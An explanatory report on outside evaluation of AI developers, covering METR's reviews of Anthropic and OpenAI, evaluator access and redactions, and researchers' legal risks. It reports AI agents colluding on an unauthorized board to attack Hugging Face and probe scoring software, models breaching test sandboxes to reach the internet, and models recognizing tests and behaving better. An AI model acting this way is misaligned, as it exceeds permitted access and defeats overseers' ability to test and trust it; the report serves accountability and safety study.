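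No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could redact or anonymize non-public information about itself, and METR explicitly noted redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal. Companies could also leave silently at any time before approving the use of their non-public information.

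Suppose six companies join such a pilot and two leave after reading their private reports. The public report would look the same as if only four had taken part. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the report will make the industry look safer than it is. There is no evidence that any company left this pilot, but under its terms the public would not have learned of a departure. METR conceded that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The four competitors might not have joined without the option to leave.

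METR carried out a second exercise from August to October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The pilot is the best-documented case of outside access at Google and Meta. xAI was not one of the four companies in it, although METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free use of their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a diverse group of external testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. These overall rankings depend on much more than outside access, so they are only weak evidence about it. All three companies are also due to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord.

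### A dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and the company endorsed editorial independence for assessors. In a public letter, evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

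Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

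These replies leave much of Reuters' story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's denial may be accurate for October, but its staff had approved METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol less than four months earlier. METR and Redwood also couldn't disclose redactions from their summer exercise. OpenAI was therefore either describing a recent change or leaving out some of its arrangements. Reuters' account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, who may have had a stake in the outcome.

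The companies also feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. One remedy under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, but staff are unlikely to criticize a safety decision in front of an observer from their company. Another was to bar a person embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder for evaluators to compare developers.

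### Anthropic's three tiers

METR published its own conditions on October 14. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators publish their assessments promptly and be open about redactions and the limits of their access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters reported that they divide evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
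|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic was also arranging work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

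Six METR researchers have Anthropic computers and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

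News reports disagree about what METR cannot access. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits. An earlier version of its story, which CNA published as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead reported that Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture. UA.News gives the same account as CNA.

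The difference matters most for architecture, the basic design of a model. Some designs could make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. If METR can see the design, it can check for this problem and report its conclusion, even if it can't publish the design itself. Otherwise, it has to rely on the model's behavior and on what Anthropic tells it.

Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic demands a redaction, METR can disclose the redaction, explain what kind of information is missing and object publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself. Readers still couldn't judge who was right, but an unjustified redaction would at least be somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer exercise, readers might never have known that anything was missing.

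These terms largely meet METR's demand for openness, and METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and limitations of its work. It is less clear whether they meet the other two conditions. Encouraging employees to talk to METR does not guarantee that their managers won't find out what they said. Reuters also mentions no deadline for publication, so a company that can't veto a report could still delay it with a long argument over redactions.

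### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI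 agents think.

Wang said OpenAI had fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. All three called the official explanations inadequate, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI later said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who had urged it to keep working with outside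 researchers. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside the company can determine whether these dismissals were justified. Its wording suggests that contact with evaluators was at least part of its complaint. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals may lead employees to say little to future evaluators, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which answers are safe.

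### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | What it may publish |
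|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
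| Transluce, six weeks | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, safety documents and approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyze the inside of models during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

(In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.)

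Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit of specific claims. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether hard tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms resemble METR's at Anthropic.

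Apollo's access to employees is much more restricted. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system, and Apollo finds no record of it. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence that employees are best placed to provide.

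METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the survey of misbehavior METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle to a wider assessment of monitoring, but they have not agreed on what it will cover.

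Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make models safer without helping the public judge whether OpenAI's claims are true. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

As of November 23, METR had listed no report under the November agreement among its publications. METR's October report on OpenAI's monitoring came from the summer exercise. If the other engagements began on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

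Critics complained that this fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Korbak called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

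The critics are right about the promise, because an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. The assessments can still be useful, since METR doesn't need Slack to find misbehavior in the records of a training run, and a precise answer to one question may be more valuable than a vague opinion about the whole company. A more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would require interviews and internal messages.

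### The limits of invited access

Even with generous access, a small team has a great deal to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR to spend most of its capacity just keeping up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped that other developers would copy Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes both men, whose firms sell security services.

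The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's concern. Its researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people can still do useful work if they concentrate on a few important questions, but finding no problems there would be little evidence about the areas they didn't examine.

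The bank comparison is also weak because a bank can't replace its examiner, who answers to a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that privileged access "comes at a cost". Even so, the companies didn't necessarily choose weak evaluators. METR has published criticism of both companies, and thezvi, who doubts OpenAI's terms, calls its four choices good. But a less forthcoming company could choose less demanding evaluators and describe the result in the same words.

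Deeper access also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of outside cybersecurity tests and reached the public internet. AISI ran one of the tests, and Irregular, a private security firm, ran the others. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic, and had switched off filters that would have hidden the model's full abilities. Irregular had meant to isolate its tests but configured them wrongly. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

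A developer has a safety reason to restrict outside testing, as well as commercial ones, and an evaluator may find it hard to tell which is behind a refusal. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that somebody had stolen a key for using public models and that attackers had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

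## What have outside reviews of developers' risk reports found?

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It mostly agreed that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but it repeatedly criticized Anthropic's arguments for that conclusion. These criticisms matter even when the conclusion is right, because a developer may use the same bad argument again for a more dangerous model.

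### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes without being asked. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same would hold for future models within certain limits. METR read drafts with and without redactions and questioned Anthropic's staff before publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on October 28.

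METR agreed that the risk was low, both for the two models and for later ones within those limits. It found the evidence clear and reasonably complete, and considered the redactions justified on balance, but it objected to parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If so, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning should catch any elaborate plan. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks it meant, and that the claim didn't cover simple thoughts, such as noticing a test. METR added that Opus 4 might act on "instinctual" bad reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. It considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models improve.

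In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR read an unredacted version and other materials. In March it agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model behaves badly. Opus 4.6 may have recognized some of the tests and behaved better in them. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

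METR said it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic didn't have it when it released the model. It is also weaker evidence against rare, hidden sabotage than against frequent, obvious misbehavior.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic separately argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. A model that could do researchers' work might advance dangerous science, or the development of more powerful AI, faster than anyone could prepare for it.

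Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey about the use of its models, but its public report only summarized the results. METR saw some of this material, partly through earlier work with Anthropic. It did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the public report.

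METR concluded in its May review that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the question wording and the lack of finer-grained answers, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Another METR survey from the same month (METR, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Respondents said that AI tools made them 3 times as fast (the median answer), but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. A company could therefore report a large or a modest effect by choosing which question to ask.

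Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nine say no and one skips the question. The company can truthfully write that nobody said yes, but not that all ten said no, because the person who skipped the question may have been unsure or may have thought the answer was yes.

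The miscount probably made little statistical difference, but the small sample mattered more. If none of nine randomly chosen employees says yes, the true share of employees who would say yes could still be as high as 28%, by the same calculation as for the 300 refusals in the first section. With ten employees, it could be as high as 26%, so even if all ten in the example had said no, a quarter of the company could still have disagreed.

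METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's reasoning focused on whether a model could fully automate research, and so missed the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before then. A model that can't run a research project alone may still write the code, debug the experiments and double the pace of the people in charge. Six months later, the possibility of such a speedup was the main issue in METR's review of the next risk report.

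METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of it automating any important field. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic had shown it was.

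METR published two versions of this review. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated version covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommended the original to readers, and each version has an appendix explaining the differences. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions. It had also published two versions of the March review, one for the report of February 11 and another for a revision dated March 3. Revising a report can correct a miscounted survey answer, though not enlarge the sample once the survey is over. Had METR published only the updated versions, readers would have seen a better report than the one Anthropic first issued and would not have known what METR had criticized.

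### A lighter review in October 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered its models up to July 15. It runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best tests. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an external review but had not used it.

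METR did review parts of the report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the chapter on misalignment. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

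The case on misalignment that reviewers had to assess in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims. For example, Anthropic claims that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behavior, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which had been METR's main worry in March.

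A reviewer with only the document can check whether the eight claims support the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic left out a test that went badly. METR had less access for this review than for its 2025 review, even though the models were more capable and Anthropic considered the risk higher.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own warning threshold?

METR had much better access for its review of the chapter on automated research. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for such research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. A company that recognizes too late that it has reached the threshold may therefore take these precautions too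 late.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgments can be correct because an early warning should come before the danger is large, but Anthropic may have misjudged whether its models had crossed the threshold.

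The same day, METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025, a period that includes July, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate is consistent with a doubling.

This figure is hard to compare directly with Anthropic's statement for two reasons. First, Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared the recent pace with an earlier period when Anthropic already had some help from AI. That would make METR's ratio too low as a measure of AI's full effect. Second, METR's ratio includes acceleration from other causes, which makes it too high.

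METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the earlier rate, bringing the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. AI alone would then double the pace only if the total speed-up reached 2.25 times, which is above METR's central estimate but well inside its interval. Including the help AI already gave in the earlier period would raise this rough estimate. "Plausible" therefore seems a fair description for July.

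Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. However, her evidence ran to October, while Anthropic's August statement covered only models up to July 15.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

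In the assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. This work was separate from METR's later role as an embedded evaluator.

METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, and data on headcount and code. They also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met with them often and spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for them. According to thezvi, citing METR's account, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

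The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. In a hypothetical case, if the index rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9 times.

This ratio depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October. According to thezvi, a reader who looked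 only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change in pace.

The ratio also depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the invented example, if the typical earlier rate were 12 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Partly for these reasons, METR's overall judgment is less precise than its measurement. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

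| Source | What the figure compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Its research with and without AI | Significant, but not yet 2 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | Recent and earlier progress, without METR's newest data | 1.7 times |
| METR's measurement, November 2026 | Growth in benchmark scores after and before October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
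| METR's overall judgment, November 2026 | Recent progress and that of March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Employees' own productivity with and without AI | About 12 times |

METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The figures of 12 and 2 needn't conflict, though. For example, AI might make 55% of the work needed for a new model 12 times as fast and leave the other 45% unchanged, perhaps because experiments still have to run for days. The work would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so the company would move only twice as fast.

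METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was told that AI mostly assisted researchers and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main cause. METR was less sure about the future. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

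An outsider could have guessed part of this from public data. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using several economic models, he estimated in every case that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. But he had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. METR's finding is considerably stronger because internal access let it measure progress in the AI models themselves and rule out one rival explanation.

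### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

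Anthropic's cuts included some of the most useful parts. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed a detailed description of the data METR had seen and METR's analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. It also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, according to Rodriguez. Readers can see the estimate but can't work out whether a different assumption would have made it 50%.

METR complained that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal for such important questions. METR also conceded that the report does not provide transparency about the evidence, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

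Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

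This is a better defense than most appeals to trade secrets, because the harm he describes would fall on the public as well as on Anthropic. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Either motive would lead to the same cuts, so a reader can't tell which one mattered more. The defense also applies only to publishing the full report. Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator or a government body without revealing it to rivals, and thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

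McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could settle whether Anthropic now believes it has crossed the threshold, but it would be weaker evidence about the size of the speed-up because it would come from Anthropic, whose August statement METR had questioned.

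### Two reviews at OpenAI

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, METR and other outsiders also reviewed its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could achieve with them. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reported that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting that the model could not have seen in training. It rejected a recommendation to run every test with a harness that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain. That expectation may be right, but OpenAI chose not to test it fully. Still, OpenAI received the advice early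 enough to change its tests, whereas METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 reports after Opus 4.6 was in public use.

The second case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents broke in between July 11 and 13, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. On August 26, METR and Redwood published their findings from the investigation at OpenAI, and OpenAI published its own technical report on how it traced and contained the attack.

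METR focused on the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The independent account adds an explanation of how and why the agents coordinated, which matters for preventing another attack. Its message counts are more reliable than its explanation of the motive, which investigators had to infer from what the agents wrote. Both accounts draw on records that OpenAI held, and the transcripts it first gave the investigators had gaps, so even if the two reports agree, they could still both be missing something that the records left out.

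### What can a reader infer from evidence only the reviewer saw?

An endorsement from a reviewer is evidence, and how much it is worth depends on how often the reviewer would endorse a false claim. Let *q* be the probability a reader gives the claim beforehand, *a* the chance that the reviewer endorses it if it is true, and *b* the chance that the reviewer endorses it if it is false. After an endorsement, the probability that the claim is true is

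*qa*/(*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. A strict reviewer endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its endorsement raises the probability to 75%. A lenient reviewer endorses 98% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so its endorsement raises the probability only to 62%. A refusal to endorse the claim lowers the probability to about 13% if the reviewer is strict and about 5% if the reviewer is lenient. A reader who suspects that a reviewer is too lenient should therefore give less weight to its praise and more to its criticism.

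METR takes no payment for this work but depends on developers' goodwill, which is a reason for some caution about its agreement that risks were low. That dependence doesn't cast doubt on its complaint that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, or on its finding that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold the company said it hadn't reached. The threshold finding also seems to have gone against what the reviewers expected, since according to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration.

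Readers can also separate what a reviewer observed from what it concluded. METR's statement that Anthropic had unreleased models with higher scores is based on records it examined, and would be false only if METR had made a serious error or been dishonest. The 80% figure is an interpretation of evidence that the researchers found ambiguous, so another competent reviewer with the same documents might have chosen a different number.

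The importance of the redactions also varies. In its report on four companies, METR noted the redactions that were important to its conclusions, so a reader who trusts it to have noted them all can judge the published argument more or less as it stands. In the November assessment, the published argument is only part of METR's case, so readers can't confirm or refute METR's conclusions from it alone.

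If Anthropic releases the three internal models, outsiders who can afford the tests could measure them and check whether the scores fit METR's trend. They still won't be able to check how much of the speed-up came from AI, because that evidence is in Anthropic's internal records.

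## What can researchers do without a company's permission?

Anyone who can buy or download an AI product can test it and publish the results without showing them to the developer first. Uninvited researchers have found serious flaws this way, and developers have fixed some of them. But developers' terms of service often forbid the most useful tests, and few developers promise not to ban or sue the people who run them.

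### What outsiders can use

A researcher can use a public chatbot, pay for an API (an interface through which software sends requests to a model), or download an open-weight model. The chatbot shows what ordinary users get, including any filters, but testing it by hand is slow. An API lets the researcher send thousands of prompts automatically, though the answers may differ from the chatbot's. With a downloaded model, the researcher can run white-box tests, which examine the model's internal workings, and the developer can't alter that copy.

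In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed that most of this research concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Researchers could run Llama themselves without risking an account, and OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. The number of published flaws in a model therefore partly reflects how easy it is to test, so a developer that bans testers may look safer than one that tolerates them.

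### Bans, lawsuits and moving targets

Researchers have to make dangerous requests to find out whether a model will help with them. In 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this testing, including jailbreaks. The companies intended these terms to deter malicious users, but could also use them to close researchers' accounts.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect them. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning or explanation while he was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions can cost users hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gives no refunds, and it also blocks their credit cards and email addresses. Most of this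 evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who did the work anyway, so it can't show how many others the rules deterred.

A ban can also weaken a result by cutting a test short. The 300 straight refusals in the first section put an upper limit of about 1% on the model's rate of harmful answers. If the developer closes the account after 40 refusals, that upper limit is about 7%.

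The legal risk is harder to judge. In the United States, a developer could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. OpenAI has argued in a copyright case that the New York Times's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The US Copyright Office has since said Section 1201 doesn't apply to several common ways of testing AI. But it granted no exemption, and other techniques may still be legally risky, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

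Developers can also change a model or its filters without telling anyone. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 400 prompts in March and to none of the same prompts in April. If the true rate were still 3% and the trials were independent, the chance of no harmful answers would be 0.97⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 200,000. Something has almost certainly changed, but the researcher can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, added a filter or treated the researcher's account differently. Readers who try the prompts in April may wrongly conclude that the March result was a mistake.

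Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and reviews applications every three months. The full $1,000 would pay for many short prompts but less than 6% of the cheapest official run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In its 2025 index, Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI no point for the program because the company didn't disclose how it chooses recipients.

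### The safe harbor proposal

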